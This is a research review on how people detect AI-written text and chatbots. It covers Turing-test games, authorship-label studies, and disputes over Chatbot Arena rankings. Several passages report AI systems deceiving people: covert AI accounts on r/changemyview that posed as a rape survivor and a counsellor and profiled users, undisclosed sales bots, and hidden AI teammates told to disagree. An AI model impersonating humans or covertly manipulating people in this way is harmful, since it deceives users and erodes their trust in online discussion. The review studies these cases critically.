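Jones and Bergen argue that a verdict does not measure human-likeness directly. It measures how well a witness fits the judge's picture of people, or how far the witness departs from the judge's picture of machines. One way to write this is as a ratio:

probability of the reply from a person, as the judge imagines people / probability of the reply from a machine, as the judge imagines machines

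The likelihood ratio for a style cue is the probability that a human would produce it divided by the probability that a chatbot would. A ratio above 1 favours "human". A judge who weighs the evidence perfectly can still reach the wrong verdict if she is mistaken about how humans or chatbots write.

This helps explain why some judges chose ELIZA as the human. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another, who was completely confident, thought ELIZA was a typical confused person. Suppose a judge believes that one person in ten would give a rude reply but only one chatbot in a hundred would. She will think a rude reply is ten times as likely to come from a person. But if ELIZA gives such replies a fifth of the time, the reply is twice as likely to come from ELIZA. The judge can make this mistake without thinking ELIZA is intelligent, because she expects every machine to behave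 like a polite modern assistant.

The same reasoning shows how a machine can beat real people. In a simplified game, the judge picks the witness who uses slang as the human, and guesses if both or neither use it. If 40% of the human witnesses use slang, a machine that always uses it wins 80% of the time, and one that never does wins 30%. The San Diego persona prompt instructed the model to use slang, leave out apostrophes, keep replies very short and not pretend to know much. These instructions are close to the cues that judges cited. The human witnesses had no such advice, and many presumably typed in ways that judges associate with machines.

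Win rates also change as judges' expectations change, even if the machines and human witnesses stay the same. If judges in the simplified game learn that slang doesn't help them identify the human, they will guess every time and both machines will win 50%. If they overreact and treat slang as a chatbot's trick, the machine that always uses it will win only 20%, and people who use slang will start losing to machines that don't. A published win rate therefore describes a machine's success with judges of a particular time and place.

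This account can explain almost any verdict after the fact, so it needs to be tested with predictions made in advance. The profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected are the best evidence of that kind, because a model of some readers' expectations successfully predicted which texts other readers would favour. Individual verdicts were much harder to predict, and the programs got only about 58% of them right. A more direct test would be to ask judges before the game how often they expect people and chatbots to make typos or dodge questions, then check whether their answers predict their verdicts.

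### Identical text with different labels

Researchers can change who readers think wrote a text by labeling it, without changing the text itself. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style, and 556 people chose which version matched the style better.

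People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time when the passages were unlabeled, 47.8% when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. Labeling GPT-4's version as Queneau's instead of as AI-written therefore made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose it.

Some of this bias may reflect Queneau's prestige, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found much the same bias, but they used only AI models as raters. In the main experiment, the models had shown a larger bias than people, choosing the AI version 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Experimenters therefore have at least as much reason to hide the source from AI models rating quality as from human raters.

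Label effects are often modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic and reliable when it was labelled as written by a human. The difference in empathy ratings was about 0.27 standard deviations, which means that if one reader from each group rated the advice, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how comprehensible the advice seemed, and advice labelled as joint work by a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

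Some studies find that authorship labels have little or no effect on overall ratings. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories and found that the label did not systematically change average ratings. But it strongly affected how much work readers imagined had gone into a story, and readers who imagined more work enjoyed the story more. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of the label. However, about 31% of participants failed a recall check, so many may not have registered the label.

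Blind tests have no labels, but a judge who becomes suspicious after the first reply may read the rest as if it were labeled as AI. If so, an awkward first reply could hurt a human witness more than an awkward reply later on. The label experiments don't test this directly, since raters in most of them judge quality or empathy instead of whether the writer is human.

### Why frequent users can spot AI articles

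In the San Diego experiments, judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not reliably more accurate. Milička and colleagues also found no effect from how often people used AI. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks ...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found a very large effect.

Their readers judged non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the rest from the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. Five who often used models for writing or editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. In signal detection terms, the first group had a sensitivity of about 0.1 and the second about 3.3.

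The first group took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences. The frequent users knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI. They also recognised words that models overuse, such as "crucial", along with predictable sentence patterns and quotations in which every speaker sounds alike.

Russell and colleagues began with five readers, noticed that the best one edited AI-written text every day, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well. If background made no difference, all four would outscore the four weaker original readers by chance only about once in 70 times. This is good evidence that background matters, despite the small numbers, although people who edit for a living may also be unusually attentive readers.

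In the best-known result, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles, including some that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. Individually, the five were right about 91% of the time on average, ranging from 79% to 96%. If five judges were each right 91% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. The near-perfect score is therefore expected when combining the votes of good but fallible readers who notice different things. A single judge in a Turing test has no other votes to correct her mistakes.

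The San Diego task was also much harder. A machine with the San Diego persona might write roughly 20 words in four short replies. If sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of words, a reader with a sensitivity of 3.3 on an 800-word article would have a sensitivity of about 0.5 on 20 words, and would find the human about 64% of the time in a three-party test. This rough calculation suggests that even an expert on articles could look fairly ordinary after five minutes of chat.

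The persona also makes detection harder for frequent users, because the machine no longer writes in the style they know. One of the five readers caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, which often used contractions and colloquial language. With o1-pro's articles, the reader relied too much on contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues that experts look for, the reader caught none of its articles.

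The studies also measured different kinds of experience. Jones and Bergen asked how often people interacted with chatbots, which groups people who ask for recipes every day with people who edit AI drafts for a living. Only the editors regularly compare a model's prose with what a human writer would have put. The survey could not separate the two groups, so its result doesn't rule out that people with editing experience are better at telling chatbots from humans.

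### Training and choosing judges

Feedback can provide some of the same practice. In the Czech experiment, some readers learned after each pair which passage was human, and they were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. In signal detection terms, feedback raised their sensitivity from about 0.2 to 0.55. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. They also relied less on the false belief that human writing is easier to read, and they were no longer wrong most often when they felt most certain.

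Other attempts at training have helped less. Readers of online profiles were only 51.2% accurate even with feedback, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier training with GPT-3 texts that raised accuracy only to about 55%. The Czech training may have worked better because readers saw two continuations of the same text, so each correction let them compare the two directly. The studies also used different texts and models, and nobody has yet isolated the cause of the better result.

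Choosing judges by profession is unreliable. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical and humanities experts could both identify ChatGPT's work, largely by its style. But academic peer reviewers surveyed in *LLM or Human?* (2026) did not do significantly better than chance at identifying who had written abstracts in their own field. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people who rated their own expertise more highly judged news articles more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, so self-rated expertise accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

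Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after about 30 articles, which they attribute to fatigue. This limit would be useful to test organisers, but the evidence for it comes from few people. The 1,054 participants averaged just over two judgements each, so fewer than one in ten could have reached 30.

A better way to choose judges is to test them on texts whose source the experimenter knows. The best scorers then need a second test on new material, because some will have been lucky. If 100 people guess at random on 20 pairs, about two will get at least 15 right. The five frequent users in the article study kept up their accuracy as a group over four more sets of 60 articles, so luck can't explain their results.

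Skill at spotting one model's writing may not carry over to another's. One of the five readers relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had no experience of Anthropic's Claude. When GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, this reader caught 97% of them and flagged none of the human ones. With Claude's articles, the reader caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

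## Open online games and bots that nobody announced

The organisers of an open online game can't choose or train their judges. Anyone can play one round or many, and some players would rather cause confusion than guess correctly. Outside such games, people may talk to a bot without realising that it might not be human.

### Human or Not?

The largest open game, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), attracted more than 1.5 million players in its first month, and they made over 10 million guesses. It paired each player with a stranger or a bot for two minutes. Players had 20 seconds to send each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. They were given personas and local news and weather, and their messages were delayed to simulate typing. Some bots left the chat if the player was offensive.

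Players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when their partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot. These last two rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.87. With 10 million guesses, chance has almost no effect on these numbers, but the choice of players and partners can still affect them a lot.

The overall score of 68% depends on how often players met bots. Jannai and colleagues write that players knew their partner would be an AI at least half the time, but the three percentages imply that only about 38% of guesses were about bots. A player who always answered "human" would therefore have been right about 62% of the time. If four partners in five had been bots, equally skilful players would have scored about 63%. Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, but most of the guesses came from chats between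 two people. The 60% for chats with bots is more relevant, although players had two minutes instead of Turing's five. Rahimov and colleagues dismiss the game as a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well.

Many players pretended to be bots. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in people's messages, but partners still judged 75% of the people who used them to be human, slightly more than the average of 73%. The players most often mistaken for bots commonly repeated lines that bots had sent them in earlier games. These players must have lowered the 73% average, though nobody knows by how much. The pretence also helped real bots pass as human, because players who received a nonsensical reply often assumed that a person was imitating a bot.

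Players could return as often as they liked and made six or seven guesses each on average. The 60% therefore combines the results of beginners and experienced players, and if practice helps, a newcomer's chance of spotting a bot may be lower. Self-selection may also have biased the result, but the direction is harder to guess. The game required no registration, so Jannai and colleagues knew little about their players except that they were online, mostly used English and liked this sort of game.

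Players also succeeded with tactics that people usually avoid with strangers and that a customer on the phone to a bank is unlikely to try. Partners recognised rude or vulgar players as human 87% of the time. Players judged vulgar bots human 48% of the time, compared with 40% for bots in general. Players who asked for things that an AI would normally refuse to do caught 65% of bots.

### Jones and Bergen's public game

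Before their controlled experiments, Jones and Bergen ran an open game, which they presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2024. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports 6,845 games by 1,979 unpaid players recruited through social media. Unlike in Human or Not?, a player in each game was either the judge or the witness, so judges didn't have to spend time proving that they were human. Judges had up to five minutes with one witness. They called GPT-4 with its best prompt human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

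Often, nobody else was online, so the software paired the player with another AI. Some players noticed this and began to assume that every witness was a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been AIs. Even in the 4,730 games they kept, only 17% of witnesses were human, and judges tended to answer "AI", which probably lowered the scores of both people and machines. Some human witnesses also posed as AIs, and a few judges knew who the witness was, in some cases because they were in the same room.

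Judges seem to have improved with practice. One GPT-4 prompt, called November, fooled 43% of judges playing their first game but only about 28% of those who had played before. Keener players may also have been more likely to keep playing, but judges' accuracy still rose with the number of games in an analysis that allowed for differences between players. Practice matters for the best prompt's 49.7% score because 709 of its 855 games were against first-time judges. In first games, the prompt scored 51% and real people scored 63%.

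In the controlled study that Jones and Bergen published in 2024, GPT-4, people and ELIZA all scored within five points of their scores in this public game. This suggests that trolls and empty waiting rooms did not badly distort the game's results for those three witnesses. But GPT-3.5 scored 50% in the controlled study and no more than 20% with any prompt listed for the public game, so open games don't reliably predict the results of controlled studies.

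Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 a prompt from Human or Not?, and it fooled judges in 21% of 43 games. The 95% interval, about 11% to 35%, is below the 40% that bots achieved in the original game. Jannai and colleagues used many prompts, and this may have been one of their weaker ones. The longer conversations and more suspicious judges in Jones and Bergen's test could also explain the gap.

### The Turing Hotel

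*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a game in which every player was both judge and witness. 17 people and 19 AIs joined from different places, and a program sorted them into chat rooms of four. After three minutes of talk on any subject, each player, including the AIs, judged which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans were in the room.

People's accuracy was 72% and the AIs' was 47%. These figures seem to count every verdict on every participant separately, since the paper breaks accuracy down by the model behind each AI. However, the paper states that an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. A random guess would meet that standard one time in eight, so 72% would be remarkable. People were right half the time when they called someone human, and they recognised 66% of the humans they met. Those two rates fit an accuracy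 of 72% if about 28% of the participants people judged were human.

On that reading, a judge who called everybody an AI would also have scored 72%. But people could tell humans from AIs to some extent, since they called 66% of humans human and only about 25% of AIs. That gives a d' of about 1.1, higher than in the other games.

| Game | Time | Machines judged human | People judged human | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
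| Human or Not? | 2 minutes | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen's public game (best GPT-4 prompt) | 5 minutes | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| Turing Hotel (calculated) | 3 minutes | About 25% | 66% | About 1.1 |

The hotel's machines were easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the group format. They were small open models, and their prompts did not mention the game. One prompt described a 62-year-old librarian who gave formal explanations with references, while the people in the room wrote about five words at a time. Thirteen of the 17 people also had a background in computing. The hotel's designers kept the prompts generic, partly to avoid giving the machines an artificial advantage, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-coached model would do in a group.

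The format creates a problem that two-person chats don't have. Each AI sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person, so judges saw much more of the machines than of the humans they were trying to find. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller variant in which two people and one chatbot talk together. Each person tries to find the other, so the two have a reason to help each other.

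### AI comments on r/changemyview

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post replies there without telling anyone. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, used a language model to pick the best, and usually waited about 15 minutes before publishing it. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

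The replies earned deltas 17% of the time when the models saw only the post, and 18% when they also had a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. Other users' direct replies earned deltas 3% of the time. A model trained to write in the forum's style earned them 9% of the time, so sounding more like a member did not make it more persuasive. These figures don't measure whether readers thought a person had written the replies.

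The draft offers only one observation on that question, that users "never raised concerns" about AI having written the comments. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. If none of them drew an accusation, the true rate of open accusation was probably below about one in 600.

The rate of suspicion could have been much higher. The researchers don't explain how they looked for concerns, and they never asked users what they had thought. A reader who suspects a bot can also scroll past or report the account privately. The forum's rules may have discouraged accusations too. In their announcement of the experiment, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators reassured members that Rule 3 did not prevent them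 from discussing these fake accounts. They added that Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can recognise an account as fake without knowing who runs it. It can also use evidence that readers never see, such as how an account was created and how it behaves across the site.

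### The dispute over consent

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Labelling each comment would indeed have defeated the study's purpose, but that does not explain why they did not ask the moderators for permission, which the moderators said they would have refused.

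The moderators also objected to the identities the accounts claimed. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without returning to the ethics committee. The researchers gave a model users' posting histories so that it could guess their personal details. In instructions that appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent.

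The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

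Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argues in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the study harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating with people. This harm does not depend on anyone having noticed the bots at the time. Members who now suspect every stranger will also doubt real people, including survivors of abuse.

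Because of the secrecy, the largest experiment of this kind on a public forum also has no detection rate. The researchers could have estimated how many users had suspected an AI by contacting them soon afterwards and asking whether anything had seemed odd.

### Sales calls, work teams and video calls

In an older field experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were those of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less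 empathetic. Their reaction was stronger than in most of the experiments that put different labels on the same text.

Sales figures are only indirect evidence of detection. If 30% of customers had recognised the undisclosed bot early in the call and reacted as the informed customers did, its sales would have been about 24% lower than if nobody had. Its sales matched those of the proficient workers, so either few customers recognised it or those who did minded less than customers who were told. The calls were also highly structured, so the bot could keep to subjects it handled well. The technology predates today's language models, and a freer conversation might have exposed it.

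More recent studies have asked people directly, though in organised experiments rather than ordinary life. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed 905 people in three-person teams for a ten-minute text discussion without telling them that a teammate might be an AI. Of these, 627 had at least one AI teammate. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure", and had limited ability to tell them apart. Participants' suspicions were also nearly useless in the similar 2026 study of online work groups.

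The undetected teammates who were told to disagree still made people feel less safe speaking up, and this effect remained after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well people detected AI. AI participants can also help a discussion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students joined four-day online discussions. In human-only discussions, 63% of students got no reply, compared with 27% or less in discussions with AI participants. The students' own comments also covered a wider range of ideas when AI took part.

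Live video gives people more to notice. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) collected video calls in which people were not told at the start that they were talking to an AI. Some later reported realising within ten seconds, because of odd facial movements or lag, while others never realised. However, participants reported how long they took to realise only after reading in the questionnaire that they had talked to an AI, so those who had felt only a vague unease may have remembered it as recognition.

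### Warned and unwarned judges

A judge in a Turing test knows that she may be talking to a machine, so she looks for signs of one. In everyday life, she first has to suspect it. Her chance of catching a bot is therefore:

chance of catching it = chance of suspecting a bot × chance of identifying it once suspicious

Tests measure only the last of these. If a warned judge would catch 60% of bots, as in Human or Not?, but only one person in ten wonders whether they are talking to a bot, 6% of people will catch it. The one in ten is an invented figure, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. It probably varies a lot between a sales call, a dating app and a political forum, and rises after a scandal like the one on Reddit.

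The calculation is also too simple because people don't become suspicious at random. Someone who starts to wonder whether an account is a bot has often noticed something strange, so she may be more accurate than a player who was told to wonder at the start of a game. She may also have weeks instead of minutes, and can look through the account's history, ask a friend or suggest a phone call. A bot that would go undetected in a five-minute game might be caught by these checks. But many online encounters are brief, and someone who reads a single comment may never have a reason to check.

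Suspicion of bots also harms real people who are mistaken for them. Players of Human or Not? took 27% of their human partners for bots, and judges in Jones and Bergen's public game made the same mistake about 34% of theirs. Such mistakes are harmless in a game. But if 50 of a forum's 1,000 members were bots and everyone else judged them as accurately as the players of Human or Not?, a typical human member would correctly suspect about 30 bots and wrongly suspect more than 250 people.

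People already mistake humans for bots outside games. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads about uncertain identities, including one from a user of the dating app Bumble whose match took him for an AI bot and stopped replying. The threads came from keyword searches, so they can't show how common the problem is.

A machine's success rate with warned judges therefore probably underestimates how often it would go unnoticed in a similar conversation without a warning. The rate is a poor guide to longer deceptions, in which the target has time to become suspicious and outside evidence to check. It also doesn't measure how much harm a bot would do, since the contrarian teammates changed how people felt whether or not they passed as human.

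To measure how often people detect a bot without being warned, researchers could ask them to join a study of online discussion, as Yan and colleagues did, and explain the deception afterwards. The first question should be open, such as whether anything about the other participants seemed unusual, because mentioning AI would alert people to the possibility of a bot. Researchers should also ask people who met only humans the same question, to measure how often people suspect a bot when none is present.

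## Blind side-by-side votes between chatbots

Voters on a chatbot arena know that both answers come from machines, so they don't have to judge whether either came from a human. They vote for the better answer, and the platform turns the votes into a public ranking.

### One vote on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known platform of this kind, a visitor enters a request, such as a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and sees answers from two chatbots side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The platform reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined a public log of nearly 1.8 million such votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors chose one of the answers in 64% of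 votes, called a tie in 19% and rejected both answers in 17%.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. It also sells evaluations, which were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) says Arena now measures factual accuracy and performance on tasks such as coding, as well as preference.

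### From votes to ratings

A chatbot's plain win rate depends on its opponents. One that wins 60% of its votes against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

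If two chatbots are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. As the gap in strength grows, the stronger chatbot's chance approaches 100%. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie or a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each chatbot.

Arena publishes the results on the scale used for chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A chatbot that beats another 73% of the time has a lead of:

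a − b = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.995

0.995 × 400 / ln(10) ≈ 173 points

A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%. Chatbots ranked next to each other can therefore be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

The model can also compare chatbots that voters have never judged side by side. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A's lead over C is 346 points, which predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. This works only if the gaps in strength add up. If C happens to be very good at the kind of question on which A is weak, A's real win rate against C could be much lower, and a single rating per chatbot could not reflect that.

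Models also need to keep being compared as new ones arrive. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the platform officially listed only 47 as retired. Votes on a retired model come from the prompts and opponents of its day, so its rating may be a poor guide to how it would do against newer models. The platform has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

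### Who votes, and on what

Both chatbots in a battle answer the same prompt, so an easy question gives neither an advantage. But the ratings depend on what visitors ask. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the visitors as a large community of model enthusiasts. Among the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, the most active 1% of voters cast 22%. In the same data, 57% of prompts were in English and 86% of conversations ended after a single exchange. A chatbot that loses track in long conversations would therefore lose few votes because of it. A hospital or a law firm might rank the same chatbots differently.

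Developers can also benefit from visitors' prompts by training their models on them. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how human voters would choose. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but it would be surprising if training on visitors' prompts did not help at all in winning their votes.

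Some developers get much more of this practice material than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9%. LMArena contested this and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. Most of the disagreement is about definitions. LMArena's figure includes models whose weights anyone can download but whose training code or data is not public. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total for the two categories to 38.6%.

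### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same unfinished NVIDIA model into a chat assistant, and people at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers in blind votes. When voters picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

A longer answer may win because it contains more that is useful, or because it looks more thorough. To estimate how chatbots would compare if their answers looked alike, statisticians add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

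P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, list items, headings or bold passages). For length, the first step is to divide the difference by the total. If A's answer has 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and B's has 100, this gives 200/400, or 0.5. The result is then rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. Each γ measures how strongly voters respond to the corresponding feature, and the computer estimates it from the votes, along with the strengths.

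The table converts published values of γ into rating points. Each figure is the average bonus an answer gets for being one standard deviation above the competing answer in that feature.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 | 68 |
| List items | 5 | 51 | 39 |
| Headings | 4 | −1 | 20 |
| Bold passages | 3 | 39 | −1 |

In Arena's figures, length matters far more than formatting. A 43-point bonus would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 56% chance of winning. The *RSI Arena* estimates come from far fewer votes and are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for length in the first round of about −6 to 64 points.

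The adjustment can change which model leads. In the first round, NVIDIA's own finished version of the model, included as a reference, scored 1182 without the style terms, while the best agent-trained model, from GPT-6 Astra, scored 1161. With the style terms, the two were level at 1095 and 1094. Adjusted ratings have been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

It is harder to say which rating is right. The statistical model can separate style from strength only because a chatbot's answers vary, and the usually wordier chatbot sometimes writes the shorter answer. If voters then prefer the other chatbot more often than usual, the model attributes the change to length. But a chatbot may write more on a question because it has more to say, and the adjustment removes some of the credit for that too.

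The adjustment may also remove too little. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the agents could use the votes on their models for further training. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cut its gap to NVIDIA's version from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. These ratings are already adjusted, so length alone should not have helped it. Perhaps 61 tokens were too few to answer most questions properly, or perhaps a single term for length cannot capture how much voters dislike very short answers. The rating model has no terms for flattery, jokes or a warm tone, so a chatbot can still gain votes with them.

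### Recognising the chatbot

The vote is blind only if the answers do not reveal which chatbots wrote them. A visitor can ask a chatbot for its name, and some chatbots will give it. According to the platform's description, reproduced in SourceForge's *Chatbot Arena*, a vote will not count if a chatbot's identity is revealed.

This rule can't cover a visitor who recognises a chatbot by its habits. Enthusiasts who use several models every day may well know how their favourite opens an answer or lays out a list, just as the frequent users in the study of AI-written articles knew which words ChatGPT overuses. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often voters guess correctly. To take invented figures, if one voter in ten recognised a chatbot and was ten percentage points more likely to vote for it as a result, its win rate would rise by one percentage point and its rating by about 7. An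 effect of that size would probably matter mostly for close rankings. Someone who deliberately learned a model's habits in order to raise its ranking could distort the results more.

### Private versions

A developer can also improve its score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues sampled battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

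Picking the highest of many scores helps a developer partly because the versions differ, and the developer learns which one voters like most. It also helps because every score contains some luck, and the highest probably contains more good luck than the rest. To show the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by their employer, Cohere, without telling the platform they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

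LMArena replied that the difference is statistical noise because the margins of error overlap. The copies were identical, so the difference must be noise. But this does not answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the higher score still gets a better ranking.

The two sides also disagreed about how much testing several versions raises a score. In a summary box, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that testing ten versions added about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. More tests should not produce a smaller gain, so either at least one figure must be wrong or the two must rest on different assumptions. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. Its own analysis puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

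A rough calculation supports the platform's figure if the versions' ratings differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties or "both are bad", a rating has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions should score about 11 points, or 2.25 standard errors, above their average. The gain is larger if the versions differ in quality. For instance, if their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be about 40 points better than the average.

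LMArena sees nothing wrong with the second kind of gain, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It adds that luck fades as new visitors vote on the released version, which is a good answer to the concern about luck. But the version developers choose this way is the best at winning votes from Arena's visitors, and it may not be the best at anything else. A rival who entered only one version also had no chance to choose.

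Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about whether every developer had that chance. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. LMArena says that its rules have been public since March 2024 and that anyone may enter as many versions as the system can handle. It promised to state this explicitly and plans to label a released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than ten versions at once. Both sides had a stake in the ranking, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them had entered Cohere's models in it.

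In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 model, Maverick, rose to second place, which puzzled users who did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, repeats TechCrunch's explanation that Meta might have entered a version slightly different from the one users could get, "optimized for conversationality". If so, the votes may have been accurate, but for a different chatbot. Singh and colleagues note that the platform did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

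### Rising standards

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the developer has changed it, but the users may have changed. To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues looked only at votes on models that stay the same. Some developers publish dated versions that they promise not to alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and anyone can check that a downloadable model still has the same weights. The log contained 1,260,967 votes between two such unchanging models.

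Voters judged the same pairs of models more harshly in 2024 than in 2023, so the models were not the reason for the change. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs met often in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

In 2024, when most of the voting took place, rejections of both answers rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If voters had become less attentive or started pressing buttons at random, they would have picked the stronger model less often.

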